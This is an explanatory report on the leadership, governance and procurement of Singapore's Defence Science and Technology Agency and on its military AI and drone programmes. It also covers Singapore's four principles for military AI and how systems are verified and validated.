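# The leaders of Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency and military AI

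## What DSTA is and who leads it

The Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) is the Singapore government body that buys, engineers and integrates technology for the country's armed forces. Its projects include submarines, fighter aircraft, data networks and military artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that helps commanders sort information and drones that carry out a task without step-by-step piloting. Roy Chan has led the agency as chief executive since 1 September 2026. He took over from Ng Chad-Son, who left to become one of the two permanent secretaries (the most senior civil servants) at the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF).

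### Mandate

DSTA is a statutory board, which in Singapore means a public body that Parliament sets up by its own Act and that is legally separate from its parent ministry. Such a body can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, but a minister can still direct it. DSTA was formed on 15 March 2000, when eight parts of MINDEF merged, according to DSTA's *Two Awesome Decades of Defence Technology and Engineering*. Singapore Statutes Online's *Defence Science and Technology Agency Act 2000* (2000) lists all eight, including the ministry's procurement division, research directorate, and organisation for command and computer systems, as well as a medical research institute and the office for military land.

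Singapore Statutes Online's *Defence Science and Technology Agency Act* (2001) gives the agency twelve functions. DSTA advises MINDEF on defence science and technology. It manages the purchase of weapons and command systems, writes software, checks quality, constructs military buildings and runs research programmes. It also does systems engineering, which means making many separate components work as a whole. AI is not listed separately, but it hardly needs to be, since the list already includes software and command systems and the minister may assign the agency further functions. The section on functions creates no duty that a court can enforce, which limits outsiders' ability to challenge the agency over them.

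DSTA also has an investment arm, Cap Vista, which puts money into start-ups whose technology might serve defence and security.

### The bodies around it

Several other organisations work on the same systems as DSTA, and news reports easily confuse them. MINDEF's *Defence Science and Technology* groups DSTA with DSO National Laboratories, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies and four of the ministry's own offices as the "Defence Technology Community". The ministry says that community and the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) together have 5,000 scientists and engineers, a figure that covers far more than DSTA.

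DSO, the research laboratory, has been a not-for-profit company since 1997, and MINDEF describes it as the country's largest defence research and development organisation. DSO develops technology that Singapore cannot or does not want to buy, while DSTA carries out the ministry's technology plans, acquires equipment and builds infrastructure. The Act also lets DSTA run research programmes, so the two differ mainly in emphasis. The Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies is a technical agency inside MINDEF that works on cyber defence, counter-terrorism and hostile information operations.

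The SAF uses what these bodies deliver, but it also has its own AI engineers, so the usual description of DSTA as builder and the SAF as user fits ships and aircraft better than software. These engineers belong to the Digital and Intelligence Service, the SAF's fourth service alongside the army, navy and air force. MINDEF's recruitment notice *Principal AI Engineer* places the SAF Artificial Intelligence Centre within that service and lists the engineer's duties as charting AI strategy, guiding the building and validation of models, and testing new machine-learning tools. The service also has a Digital Ops-Tech Centre with its own software developers, according to DIS's *Our Commands*. That centre belongs to the SAF C4 & Digitalisation Command, one of two commands the service formed in a restructuring announced in MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

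The ministry's own staff set policy. According to MINDEF's *Organisation*, the Future Systems and Technology Directorate draws up long-term research plans and funds the research. The Technology Strategy and Policy Office writes technology policy, the Industry and Resources Policy Office governs procurement and the management of capabilities, and the Defence Technology Collaboration Office handles partnerships with foreign governments. So when a Singaporean official announces a military AI policy, it is normally MINDEF's, even where DSTA engineers will have to implement it.

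### The chief executives since 2011

Four people have run DSTA since 2011. The dates below come from MINDEF's 2021, 2024 and 2026 releases, all titled *Change in Chief Executive of Defence Science and Technology Agency*.

| Chief executive | Took office | Next post |
|---|---|---|
| Tan Peng Yam | 1 January 2011 | Chief Defence Scientist, MINDEF |
| Mervyn Tan | 15 May 2021 | Vertex Holdings, then ST Engineering |
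| Ng Chad-Son | 15 May 2024 | Permanent Secretary (Defence Development), MINDEF |
| Roy Chan | 1 September 2026 | In office |

Tan Peng Yam led DSTA for more than ten years, far longer than either of his next two successors. Cap Vista's *Tan Peng Yam* lists public administration medals going back to 1997 and an honorary fellowship from the federation of South-East Asian engineering organisations, which suggest a long career in defence engineering. When he left, MINDEF praised his work on partnerships, staff training and the response to COVID-19, and referred to "the latest technologies" without naming AI or unmanned systems. In an interview that DSTA reprinted for its twentieth anniversary, he emphasised that the agency had to be "adaptive and agile" and able to adopt commercial technology.

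Mervyn Tan commanded the air force before he led DSTA. He had also been Director of Military Intelligence, while also responsible for the SAF's command, communications and computer systems, and then Deputy Secretary (Technology) at MINDEF. He holds an engineering degree from the University of Sydney and an MBA from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MINDEF credited him with work on submarines, helicopters and a balloon-borne surveillance system during his three years at DSTA, and with digital work on cloud computing, command systems, cyber defence and training simulators. This list also omits AI.

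Ng followed nearly the same path. He joined the SAF in 1994, held the same combined intelligence and communications post, and became Deputy Secretary (Technology) in 2022. The main difference is that he headed the research and enterprise division at the Ministry of Trade and Industry from 2010 to 2012. He studied engineering at the University of Pennsylvania and management at Stanford. When he left DSTA, MINDEF credited him with having "advanced transformational developments such as drones, robotics, counter-drone systems, and artificial intelligence", the first of the three farewells to mention any of these.

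The change in wording indicates that by 2026 MINDEF regarded AI and drones as work a DSTA chief should be credited for. Little more should be read into it, because farewell notices are courtesies a few lines long and big programmes outlast the people in charge of them. The Invincible-class submarines, for example, are listed among the achievements of both Mervyn Tan and Ng. The wording also doesn't separate what Ng started from what he inherited. He had already led the ministry's research planning as Deputy Secretary (Technology), so some of the AI work that reached DSTA in his time may go back to choices he made before he arrived.

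Roy Chan took over after five and a half years inside DSTA, which has to carry out acquisition policy, whereas Mervyn Tan and Ng had both come straight from the ministry post responsible for writing that policy and looking after the research budget. Chan joined the defence technology community in 1998 and became DSTA's Deputy Chief Executive (Operations) on 15 February 2021, three months before Tan Peng Yam stepped down, so he served as deputy to all three of his predecessors in the table. MINDEF describes his experience as systems engineering, managing large programmes and interoperability, meaning the ability of different systems to work together. He has degrees from the Victoria University of Manchester and the Naval Postgraduate School, and France made him a knight of its National Order of Merit in 2025.

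His biography does not mention AI, but interoperability matters for AI because a tool that cannot draw on existing sensors and networks is of little use to a commander. One of his first public engagements as chief executive was the steel cutting for two more submarines in Wismar, Germany, on 29 September 2026. According to DSTA's *Spotlight*, he spoke there about agility, innovation and collaboration.

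Two former chiefs have since joined ST Engineering, Singapore's large home-grown defence contractor. Tan Peng Yam became MINDEF's Chief Defence Scientist in May 2021 and joined the ST Engineering board that August, The Edge Singapore reported. Mervyn Tan first went to the venture capital firm Vertex Holdings, where he invested in start-ups in fields including AI and quantum technology. On 1 June 2025 he joined ST Engineering as chief operating officer for technology and innovation and president of its defence and public security business. ST Engineering (2025) had announced the appointment that April. Over about seven years, he had helped write MINDEF's procurement policy, run the agency that makes purchases under it, and joined one of that agency's suppliers.

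Ng, who ran DSTA until August, went back to the ministry. The Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirement and Appointments* (2026) lists three posts for him from 1 September 2026: Permanent Secretary (Defence Development), and two in the Prime Minister's Office, one for national research and development and the other for science and technology policy across the public sector. These posts give him a large say in both civilian and defence research.

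### The present management

Chan's promotion led to a small reshuffle. In June 2026, DSTA's *Chief Executive's Office* page listed Loke Mun Kwong as deputy for both strategic development and national engineering. By late November, the current version of *Chief Executive's Office* listed Loke in Chan's old job, Deputy Chief Executive (Operations), and Ang Jer Meng, until then the director of Air Systems, in Loke's two former roles. Gayle Chan remained Deputy Chief Executive (Information), and Mui Whye Kee remained Group Technology Officer.

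Below them are the programme centres, the divisions where DSTA's engineers work. Those closest to AI and autonomy have these heads:

| Programme centre | Director |
|---|---|
| Information | Ong Khoon Kiat |
| Digital Hub | Reman Chim |
| Air Systems | Alex Lee |
| Naval Systems | Ong Li Koon |
| Land Systems | Cai Jialing (acting) |
| C3 Development | Chia Wan Yin |
| Systems Engineering and C3 Centre | Kelvin Lim |
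| Masterplanning and Systems Architecting | Steven Phee |

C3 stands for command, control and communications. Steven Phee's centre works with the SAF on new concepts and on the overall design that individual systems must fit into. Kelvin Lim's centre does the early planning and engineering of command systems for the SAF and civilian agencies. Ong Khoon Kiat rose within his centre. DSTA's *National Day Awards Recipients* lists him in an earlier post there, in charge of technology development and collaboration.

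Nobody at this level has AI or autonomy in their title, and the page doesn't show which centre reports to which deputy. AI and autonomy work seems to be divided by type of equipment. The same awards list includes a director for unmanned aircraft development within Air Systems, which suggests that drones are handled by the air engineers, not by a separate autonomy office. This makes it hard to name a single manager responsible for any one AI project.

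### Who decides what

The Minister for Defence, Chan Chun Sing, who is also Coordinating Minister for Public Services, oversees DSTA. Under the Act he can issue directions to DSTA, demand information about its activities, set the number of directors on its board and widen its powers. The board is responsible for the agency's policy and general administration, and may delegate its powers to committees, individual directors or staff. The chief executive runs the agency under the board. The Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018 governs the chief executive's appointment and removal.

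The Act's sections on direction and management give the permanent secretary no role, but the office has great influence in practice. According to SMRT's *More about Mr Neo Kian Hong*, Neo's portfolio as an earlier permanent secretary covered defence research and technology, capability development and acquisitions, and defence administration. He also chaired both DSTA and DSO while he held the post.

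Melvyn Ong, a former Chief of Defence Force, still chairs DSTA, and Ng is an ordinary member of the board, according to both DSTA's own list of directors and the entry of 13 November 2026 in Singapore Government Directory's *Defence Science and Technology Agency*. Ong became Permanent Secretary (Defence Development) in June 2023, according to Public Service Division's *Appointment of Permanent Secretary (Defence Development) for Ministry of Defence* (2023). He handed that post to Ng on 1 September 2026 and is now permanent secretary only at the environment ministry. This may be a new arrangement or a handover that is not yet complete. Either way, Ng now helps to oversee the agency he ran until August, from both the board and the ministry.

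The board has thirteen members, and Roy Chan is not one of them. Besides Ng, three members come from the defence establishment: Vice-Admiral Aaron Beng, who is Chief of Defence Force, and two deputy secretaries at MINDEF. One of the deputy secretaries, Yew Chee Leung, holds the technology post that Mervyn Tan and Ng held before him. The remaining members are mostly from business, though one, Tulika Mitra of the National University of Singapore, is a computer scientist. One of the business members, Teo Ming Kian, is chairman of ST Engineering, a major supplier, so he helps govern the agency that evaluates his company's bids. DSTA has rules for such cases that apply to individual contracts. Under its *Overview of Defence Procurement*, an officer with authority to approve a purchase must declare any potential conflict of interest and, if necessary, withdraw.

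MINDEF and the SAF define what they need and seek approval for it. DSTA then finds suppliers, invites and evaluates bids, obtains approval to buy and signs the contract, according to its *Collaborate with Us*. For major purchases, the evaluators use the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which scores each bid against weighted criteria. The criteria in MINDEF's *Defence Procurement* include performance, growth potential, programme risk and the involvement of local industry. The evaluators see prices only after scoring the benefits. A board of at least three senior officers who took no part in the sourcing or evaluation must approve any purchase above S$90,000.

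MINDEF's showcase example of this method is the selection of the F-15SG fighter in 2005, which took seven years. Few AI products would stay current for that long. DSTA's chief executive has most control over who supplies the SAF's AI systems, how they are assessed and what they are connected to. The agency's duty to advise MINDEF gives him some influence over which systems the SAF asks for, but he cannot approve requirements.

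The public can follow only part of this. MINDEF normally invites bids openly on GeBIZ, the government's procurement website, where award notices list the supplier and price. It uses closed tenders when security, intellectual property or compatibility with existing systems requires them, and AI tools that plug into military networks could easily meet all three criteria. In early 2026, MP Kenneth Tiong asked how many defence contracts above S$10 million and S$100 million had gone through closed tenders in the past ten years. In *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing to Parliamentary Question* (2026), the minister explained the criteria but gave no numbers because, for security reasons, MINDEF does not disclose data on its defence contracts.

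## The AI and autonomy programmes DSTA's leaders have backed

Since March 2025, DSTA has announced work on AI or autonomy with five companies and a university laboratory, and it has tested drone systems its own engineers put together. Some of the software only finds information for a person, who then decides. Other programmes pick out drones on a radar screen, and the most ambitious fly an aircraft with nobody steering it. The programmes are at very different stages, and several are still research agreements.

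| Programme | Partner | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Language models for planning | Mistral, DSO | Model built and past DSO's performance threshold |
| AI agents | Mistral | Joint research announced, June 2026 |
| Radar software for spotting drones | Thales | Demonstration, March 2025 |
| Vehicle-mounted counter-drone system | SAF | Field trials, October 2026 |
| Helicopter and drone teaming | Airbus | Flight trials, January 2026 |
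| LOCUST drone swarm | SAF | Field trials, late 2025 |
| Hivemind autonomy kit | Shield AI | Local developers using it; "progressive fielding" announced, February 2026 |
| Lattice for Mission Autonomy | Anduril | Simulations planned for 2025–26 |
| Vision-language navigation | Mistral | Joint research announced, June 2026 |
| Multi-robot systems | GRASP Lab | Partnership announced, October 2026 |

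The counter-drone equipment is the closest to regular service. MINDEF listed such systems among the air defences that covered army units at the 2025 Exercise Wallaby, the SAF's yearly exercise in Queensland, Australia. The vehicle-mounted version is meant to improve equipment the SAF already has.

### Software that helps commanders decide

In March 2025, MINDEF, DSTA and DSO agreed to develop large language models with the French company Mistral AI, Asia Pacific Defence Reporter reported. Such models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions and draft documents. The partners want the models to find relevant material for officers planning missions. Gayle Chan, DSTA's deputy chief executive for information, said in support of the project that planning a mission means analysing a great deal of data in very little time.

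Part of the work is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts so that it learns, for example, local names and military vocabulary. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, but the fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's knowledge and gaps.

The partners also set out to build a new mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many smaller networks, or experts, and a router that sends each fragment of text to only a few of them. It can therefore store a lot of knowledge without running every expert at each step. But all the experts still have to be in memory, so an army running such a model on its own computers needs plenty of memory even if it saves on processing.

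The project required the model to run on their own computers. A commercial chatbot normally sends every question to its maker's servers, so it can't be used for secret plans. Mistral lets customers install its models on networks with no internet connection, where Mistral can't see the questions or switch the model off remotely. However, someone has to bring in every update by hand, and until they do, the model has no recent information.

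DSO trained the mixture-of-experts model with Mistral, according to Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI*, which doesn't mention DSTA. DSO had trained its own language models for years but had never built this type at scale. Chieu Hai Leong, who leads its language-model research, said that published papers often lag behind what works in practice, and that working with Mistral gave his team the practical knowledge directly. Some of the training text came through AI Singapore, the national AI programme. Mistral reports that the model outperformed others in its class on tests of South-East Asian languages and met DSO's threshold for operational use. Mistral published the account to promote its training system, and doesn't give scores or name the competing models. Meeting DSO's threshold is better evidence than the ranking, but it doesn't show whether officers plan faster or better with the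 model.

Under the June 2026 extension, DSTA and Mistral also agreed to develop AI agents and ways to evaluate, monitor and govern them, Asia Pacific Defence Reporter reported. These agents plan a task and carry it out in several steps using digital tools. DSTA supplies operational data and military use cases, and Mistral models and research. Ng Chad-Son, then chief executive, said that agentic AI "will be a key focus for us". Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, spoke of deploying the company's full range of AI software, which is more than the joint research the agreement describes.

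Agents are harder for officers to check than models that only retrieve documents. An officer can read retrieved documents before acting, but an agent may have completed several steps by the time anyone looks, and an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. The part of the agreement on evaluation and monitoring therefore matters at least as much as the part on building. Ng left about ten weeks after the announcement, so Roy Chan now decides how much of a focus agents remain.

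At Exercise Wallaby 2026, the air force tried an AI-enabled Helicopter Decision Support System with its Chinook transport helicopters, according to AsiaOne's *Exercise Wallaby 2026* (2026). The software helps pilots plan routes, according to Wong's *Drones, 5G battlefield comms take centre stage at SAF's largest overseas drill* (2026). Neither report credits DSTA with it. DSTA did help the air force and ST Engineering develop another tool used at the exercise, an application that lets controllers on the ground send strike information to aircraft digitally instead of reading it out over the radio. AsiaOne describes no use of AI in it.

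### Telling drones from birds

Engineers from DSTA and the French defence company Thales spent five months writing machine-learning modules to tell small drones from birds on radar, according to ASDNews' *DSTA and Thales Announce AI-Driven Co-Lab to Strengthen Singapore's Defence Systems*. A radar sensitive enough to detect a small drone also detects birds, and operators who make it less sensitive miss drones, so the software has to use other features of the signal. The modules combine patterns learned from data with physics and expert knowledge. The team showed them at the Singapore Defence Technology Summit in March 2025, when the partners also announced a joint laboratory.

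Roy Chan, then deputy chief executive for operations, spoke for DSTA. The modules reduce false alarms, and the SAF could "potentially" add them to systems it already uses. The partners didn't report the size of the reduction or how many real drones the improved radar missed, and a low rate of false alarms means little without the second figure.

DSTA was more open about problems after the 2026 field trials. The counter-drone system at Exercise Wallaby used radar and other sensors, with algorithms to distinguish enemy drones from birds and large aircraft. It then jammed the signals between a drone and its pilot to force the drone to land. DSTA and the SAF mounted different versions on pickup trucks, and these could detect and jam drones on the move. But soldiers told DSTA that the system sometimes failed to detect drones in time and that terrain sometimes made them hard to track. Ho Cheeng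 Tse, DSTA's technology development director, described these problems to Wong (2026), in *SAF puts mobile anti-drone system and airborne 5G network to the test*. Wong does not say whether the system uses any of the Thales software.

This method of jamming also depends on the enemy drone having a link to a pilot. A drone that can navigate and complete its task alone doesn't need that link, so this defence would be less useful against enemy drones with the autonomy that DSTA wants for its own aircraft.

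The SAF does some of its own work on sensing. MINDEF said the Digital and Intelligence Service would put computer-vision models on unmanned vehicles at Exercise Wallaby 2025 to detect and classify objects. Ruth Tay, who led the service's team there, told MINDEF's magazine Pioneer that too many reports were now coming in for people to analyse alone (Jong, 2025, *Exercise Wallaby 2025*).

### Drones that work with a crew or as a swarm

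The crew kept full control of the mission in the helicopter trials with Airbus and had less need to fly into dangerous areas, according to Context.ph's *Airbus and Singapore complete first HTeaming flight trials*. Airbus (2025) announced the agreement in June 2025, and the partners flew the trials at a Singapore airbase in January 2026. Airbus (2026) reported that a Flexrotor drone sent live data to the crew of an air force H225M helicopter, which let them see much further. The scenarios, including a search and rescue, were simulated.

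Before the trials, Ng had called the combination of manned and autonomous aircraft "a true force multiplier". After them, Ang Jer Meng, then director of Air Systems, told Airforce Technology that human decision-making "remains at the centre of operations". That was a fair description of these trials, since the crew used the drone mainly to help them observe. Airbus led the system's design and its installation in the helicopter.

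DSTA had a larger part in the drone swarm at Exercise Wallaby 2025. Press reports differ on the swarm's size. Jong wrote in Pioneer that it had more than 50 drones, and that the SAF and its technology partners tested more than 200 advanced systems in all. NextGen Defense reported more than 100 drones in the swarm and more than 200 drones overall, though the overall figure may come from counting every system as a drone. DSTA's *Accelerating Innovation from Lab to Battlefield* (2025) also describes a 50-drone swarm, so Pioneer's figure is safer to use.

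At the exercise, DSTA used its Low-Cost Unmanned Sense-Strike Technology (LOCUST), which lets one operator control a formation of drones on a reconnaissance mission. Another DSTA program, TACMAP, joined thousands of the drones' photographs into a single three-dimensional map. In an hour, it covered 25 times the area it had managed before. DSTA also tried a "mothership" drone for the first time, the DefendTex D155, which can carry up to eight smaller drones and release them in flight. DSTA's own robotics command system connects these machines so that they can work together.

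LOCUST started from the technology behind drone light shows. It lets one soldier control up to 200 drones, according to DSTA's *Receiving Recognition at the Public Sector Transformation Awards 2026* (2026), about four times as many as flew in the Australian swarm. In a light show, the drones normally follow paths that a computer has worked out beforehand. A reconnaissance swarm needs more than this because nobody knows in advance what it will find. The number of drones per soldier therefore measures how much piloting the system saves, but not how much each drone can decide for itself.

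LOCUST has "strike" in its name, and DSTA says it gives the army a "sense-strike capability", but the mission DSTA described in Australia was reconnaissance. Wong said an infantry battalion would test attack-capable drones at Exercise Wallaby in October 2026, but did not describe them as autonomous or connect them with LOCUST.

The main communications trial that year tested a drone-mounted 5G station, which drones and soldiers need to share video. In 2025 the station was tethered to the ground. DSTA and the SAF removed the tether for 2026, which let the drone extend coverage from a base station up to 2 kilometres away and serve an area 400 metres in radius. This is small compared with a training area five times the size of Singapore, but it may be enough for a forward unit with no other signal.

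### Hivemind and the claim of independence

Ng's strongest claims were about Hivemind, a software development kit from the American company Shield AI. Programmers use its ready-made components and testing tools to write software that flies drones. A drone running this software can finish a mission without human intervention, changing its route to avoid no-fly zones and threats. DSTA and the air force began with a few uses in 2025. In February 2026 they widened the partnership with Shield AI to more types of drone work, ASDNews (2026) reported.

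Ng said that building "our capability to independently develop and field mission autonomy is a priority". Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, said Singapore was heading towards "true sovereign autonomy", meaning the ability to write AI pilots for its own aircraft and put them into service. He said only the United States already had this ability.

Whether this is right depends on what Singapore needs to be independent of. The company says DSTA and the air force have used the kit to design, test and deploy autonomy on their own. If so, they don't have to explain a secret mission to a foreign contractor or wait for the contractor to write new code, which is a real gain for a small country with unusual needs. Ng also wanted engineers and aircrew to learn by doing, and they would keep those skills if Singapore changed suppliers.

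They still depend on the kit. Shield AI changed it within six months in response to Singapore's feedback, but it is still Shield AI's product. The announcement does not state whether Singapore holds the source code or what would happen if the company, or the US government, stopped supplying updates. Moving code from one kit to another usually takes a lot of work. Singapore can write its own autonomy software, but there is no public evidence that it could maintain that software for long without Shield AI. DSO's position with its language model looks stronger, because it set out to learn how to train such models itself and run them without an outside vendor.

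ST Engineering has chosen the same supplier. *Shield AI, ST Engineering join forces on fine-tuning drone swarms* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that the two companies became partners in February 2026 to improve how drones work with each other and with people. The partnership could spread skill with Shield AI's products through local industry, but it also means DSTA may not be able to turn to its largest local contractor for an alternative.

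In March 2025, DSTA and the air force also agreed to use Lattice for Mission Autonomy, software from the American company Anduril, to develop ways for several unmanned systems to cooperate with each other and with manned aircraft. They planned a year of demonstrations, entirely in simulation. Anduril called it the software's first international partnership. DSTA's *News Releases* for February to October 2026 include follow-ups to the Mistral and Shield AI agreements but not to this one. But DSTA hosted Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, for a discussion with senior defence officials at the Singapore Airshow in February 2026, according to its *Driving Dialogue and Partnerships at Singapore Airshow 2026* (2026).

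The navigation research with Mistral concerns orders given in words. Conventional navigation software follows coordinates and avoids obstacles, but it can do little with an order such as "follow the road past the damaged bridge". A vision-language model takes in images and text together, so it can relate the words to what the camera shows. The June 2026 agreement covers developing and fine-tuning such models for drones. DSO and Mistral are separately working on small reasoning models that can run on autonomous systems in the field. These models need to be small because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only the computer it carries.

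On 8 October 2026, five weeks after Roy Chan took over, DSTA announced a partnership on multi-robot systems with the GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. The lab says its research has uses in disaster response and infrastructure as well as national security. Such negotiations usually take months, so these probably began under Ng.

### How DSTA buys such systems

Ng wanted DSTA to buy faster. He told Shephard Media, in *Singapore's DSTA seeks wider partnerships to advance robotics and AI capabilities*, that the agency had adopted agile procurement and introduced block contracts, which give it more flexibility to use several suppliers. DSTA was also pairing local companies with foreign ones. BeeX, a Singaporean maker of autonomous underwater vehicles, is developing underwater scanning technology with the French firm EL Wave.

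DSTA's land engineers and procurement staff devised "Robotics as a Service", an arrangement to pay for the use of ground robots instead of owning them. DSTA says this let it run several experiments with the SAF more quickly and try the newest robots on the market. The arrangement suits equipment that may be out of date in two years, but it is less obviously suitable for a war, when an army needs to know that its supplier will not take the robots back and will keep repairing them.

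DSTA also adapts commercial products, as it did with the light-show technology. At Exercise Forging Sabre in 2025, the SAF flew ten Ascent Spirit drones with a DSTA reconnaissance module that let them search for targets as an autonomous swarm, according to Pioneer's *Finding their bearings amid choppy seas*. They were among 24 drones at the exercise, up from 11 in 2023. Because DSTA adds its module to a commercial aircraft, it can switch to a better aircraft when one appears.

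DSTA engineers go into the field with troops in what MINDEF calls "ops-tech teams". MINDEF says the teams began as an arrangement between DSTA and the army for exercises and later became a long-term practice. In 2025 the SAF used more than 20 new DSTA applications at Exercise Wallaby. Thio Zheng Yang, one of the engineers there, said that being on the ground "always reveals the gaps in theory". The engineers diagnosed faults and changed the systems within days.

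These methods produce quick trials. The Thales modules took five months, and the Airbus flights came seven months after the agreement. But neither announcement reported a purchase. A trial can skip much of the work that regular service requires, such as training, maintenance and safety approval, so the speed of the trials is a poor guide to how soon units will receive the equipment.

### The leaders' reasons

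DSTA's leaders mostly justify these programmes by pointing to the speed of change. In March 2025 Ng said that Singapore needed AI and autonomy "to complement our conventional systems", and that firms such as Anduril could help it develop new concepts. By February 2026 he was putting more emphasis on domestic skills and wanted a steady supply of AI specialists who understood operations. Roy Chan's reasons in March 2025 were similar to Ng's at the time. He said the Thales laboratory represented "a more agile approach to capability development" against threats that keep evolving. In October 2026 Ho said modern conflicts were rapidly changing the counter-drone field.

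Others argued for autonomy on the grounds of manpower and safety. Tseng said it would stop Singapore's military strength from depending on the size of its declining population. That is a good reason for Singapore to want autonomy, and also a good sales pitch. Teo Liang Kai, who led safety for the 2025 drone trials, told NextGen Defense that the army wanted drones to protect soldiers' lives. The air force is worried about cheap drones. Ng Kehang, an air director at Exercise Wallaby 2026, told Wong that their spread had "really hit us quite hard" because they crowd the low airspace that helicopters use.

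Defence minister Chan Chun Sing said in November 2026 that AI and robotics were advancing faster than militaries could adapt and that Singapore could not wait to see how warfare evolved, according to CNA's *Defence technology* (2026). Roy Chan's remarks at the submarine ceremony in September fit the approach he described in 2025, but they do not indicate which of Ng's AI programmes he will put first.

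## Singapore's four principles for military AI and how DSTA tests systems

Since 2021, Singapore's policy has been that military AI should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. The government sets the policy, but DSTA develops and checks much of the equipment, so it needs tests that show whether a particular drone or vessel meets those standards. DSTA has agreed to develop such tests with a South Korean ship-certification body and with Mistral.

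### What each principle requires

The government set out the principles in *Singapore's National Submission on the Topic of Artificial Intelligence*, which it sent to the United Nations in 2025. Each principle addresses a particular risk.

| Principle | Risk it answers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Emergent behaviour | A well-defined intended use; developers and users who are responsible for outcomes |
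| Reliable | Errors or inaccuracies in the output | Testing and assurance at a level that suits the use; consistent output with little unintended bias |
| Robust | Malicious actors exploiting the AI | Design that allows for cyber attacks and attacks on the AI itself; a well-documented development process |
| Safe | Failure in safety-critical settings | Safety for the vehicle or weapon, and for the people and equipment around it |

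Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody designed. It can appear when a system learns from data or meets a situation its makers did not foresee.

Reliability is how consistently a system works under ordinary conditions, such as rain, glare or a worn sensor, while robustness is how well it works when an opponent studies it and looks for ways to make it fail. A program that recognises aircraft might be right 999 times in 1,000 on normal footage but wrong every time an enemy paints a certain pattern on the wings. Tests under ordinary conditions would miss this weakness because the pattern never occurs by chance.

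Safety depends on what a system controls and who is nearby. An error that might waste a clerk's time in a stores inventory could kill someone on a flight deck. A system can also be safe without being reliable. For example, a robot truck that stops whenever it is unsure will rarely hurt anyone, but it may deliver little cargo.

In *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, Liivoja (2025) compared Singapore's principles with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and found that Singapore's seem to focus more narrowly and clearly on managing risk. Singapore makes robustness and safety separate principles, while the others treat them as parts of reliability. Singapore also puts bias under reliability, treating it mainly as a source of wrong answers, while the others deal with it separately. For example, a detector trained mostly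 on pictures of grey warships is biased in this sense if it often misses wooden fishing boats.

The documentation requirement is meant to counter the "black box effect", the difficulty of seeing why a model gave a particular answer. Good records of the training data and design choices help investigators trace a fault afterwards, but are much less useful to an operator who has seconds to decide whether to trust an answer.

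### Where the principles came from

Ng Eng Hen, then defence minister, announced the principles at the Singapore Defence Technology Summit on 12 October 2021. In the *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2021), he called them "preliminary" and said they were for the defence establishment. He mentioned DSTA only as the agency that acquires and adapts commercial AI, robotics and data tools.

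Singapore developed the principles by consulting defence technologists, military planners, policy staff and experts in international law, according to its 2025 submission. An earlier submission, dated 9 May 2024 and reprinted in a United Nations report on autonomous weapons, describes "several years of extensive consultations", which implies that the work began well before 2021. Neither the submissions nor the minister named DSTA or any of its staff as authors. DSTA engineers were probably among the technologists, but the description fits people from DSO or MINDEF equally well.

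At an international meeting in September 2024, the defence minister summarised the principles as accountability for outcomes, appropriate testing, design against threats from the start, and attention to the risks of failure (*Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, 2024). He no longer called them preliminary, and neither UN submission does. The Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Disarmament* page still lists the same four principles in almost the same words, without adding thresholds or procedures. The government says that the principles have informed how it develops, tests and deploys military AI and trains people to use it. That suggests it has more detailed internal rules, but they are not public.

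### How DSTA is turning them into tests

Engineers call this work verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in real conditions. If the specification for an unmanned boat requires it to detect a buoy 300 metres away, verification tests whether it can, and validation tests whether 300 metres leaves the boat enough time to turn in a busy strait.

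Machine-learning systems are harder to verify than conventional software, where a reviewer can inspect the rules a programmer wrote. A detector trained on thousands of pictures has no written rule for what a boat looks like, so engineers have to judge it mainly by its behaviour in many trials.

In March 2025, Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, said DSTA was working with industry, universities and researchers on frameworks to verify and validate autonomous systems that use AI, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* (2025). Speaking to reporters at the same event, Roy Chan argued that Singapore needs partners because its resources are limited, and that commercial technology often costs less than specialised defence products. He cited, for example, speech-to-text software that lets soldiers enter information while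 handling rifles. Shawn Kan, head of the SAF Artificial Intelligence Centre, named "safe, reliable and robust" AI, which covers three of the four principles, as one of his centre's main concerns.

In January 2026, DSTA signed a memorandum of understanding with Korean Register, which certifies ships and sets safety standards for them. The two will develop a framework for checking the software that unmanned surface vessels use to perceive their surroundings and steer themselves, according to MarineLink's *DSTA, Korean Register Advance Verification and Validation for Autonomous Maritime Systems* (2026). DSTA contributes systems engineering, and Korean Register contributes its knowledge of certification and maritime policy.

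Ong Li Koon, DSTA's director of Naval Systems, said the framework would "help raise the bar for the safety of autonomous navigation globally". Kim Daeheon, an executive vice president of Korean Register, expected it to produce test methods and safety guidelines, and to give regulators and the public more confidence in autonomous vessels (Ocean News' *DSTA Partners with Korean Register to Advance Verification and Validation*). These aims closely match the principles on reliability and safety. Neither mentioned deliberate attacks, which are more likely against warships than ferries, so DSTA may have to test robustness separately. The partners have not announced a pass mark, such as the share of obstacles a vessel may fail to detect.

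For AI agents, DSTA is relying on the evaluation and monitoring work in its June 2026 agreement with Mistral. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, Ng Chad-Son said the aim was "trustworthy and deployable autonomous systems". As with the vessels, the partners announced research into methods but gave no details of the methods.

### An example: testing an obstacle detector

This example is hypothetical and does not describe DSTA's method. Suppose an unmanned patrol boat has a camera and software that must detect obstacles in time to steer around them.

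Under the responsible principle, the engineers first write down the intended use. The software must detect boats and buoys more than 2 metres long, at 300 metres, in daylight and in waves up to 1 metre high. The engineers also record who is responsible for the software and which commander is responsible for sending the boat out. They then look for emergent behaviour. For instance, the software may have learned to recognise boats by their wakes, so it could miss one that is drifting.

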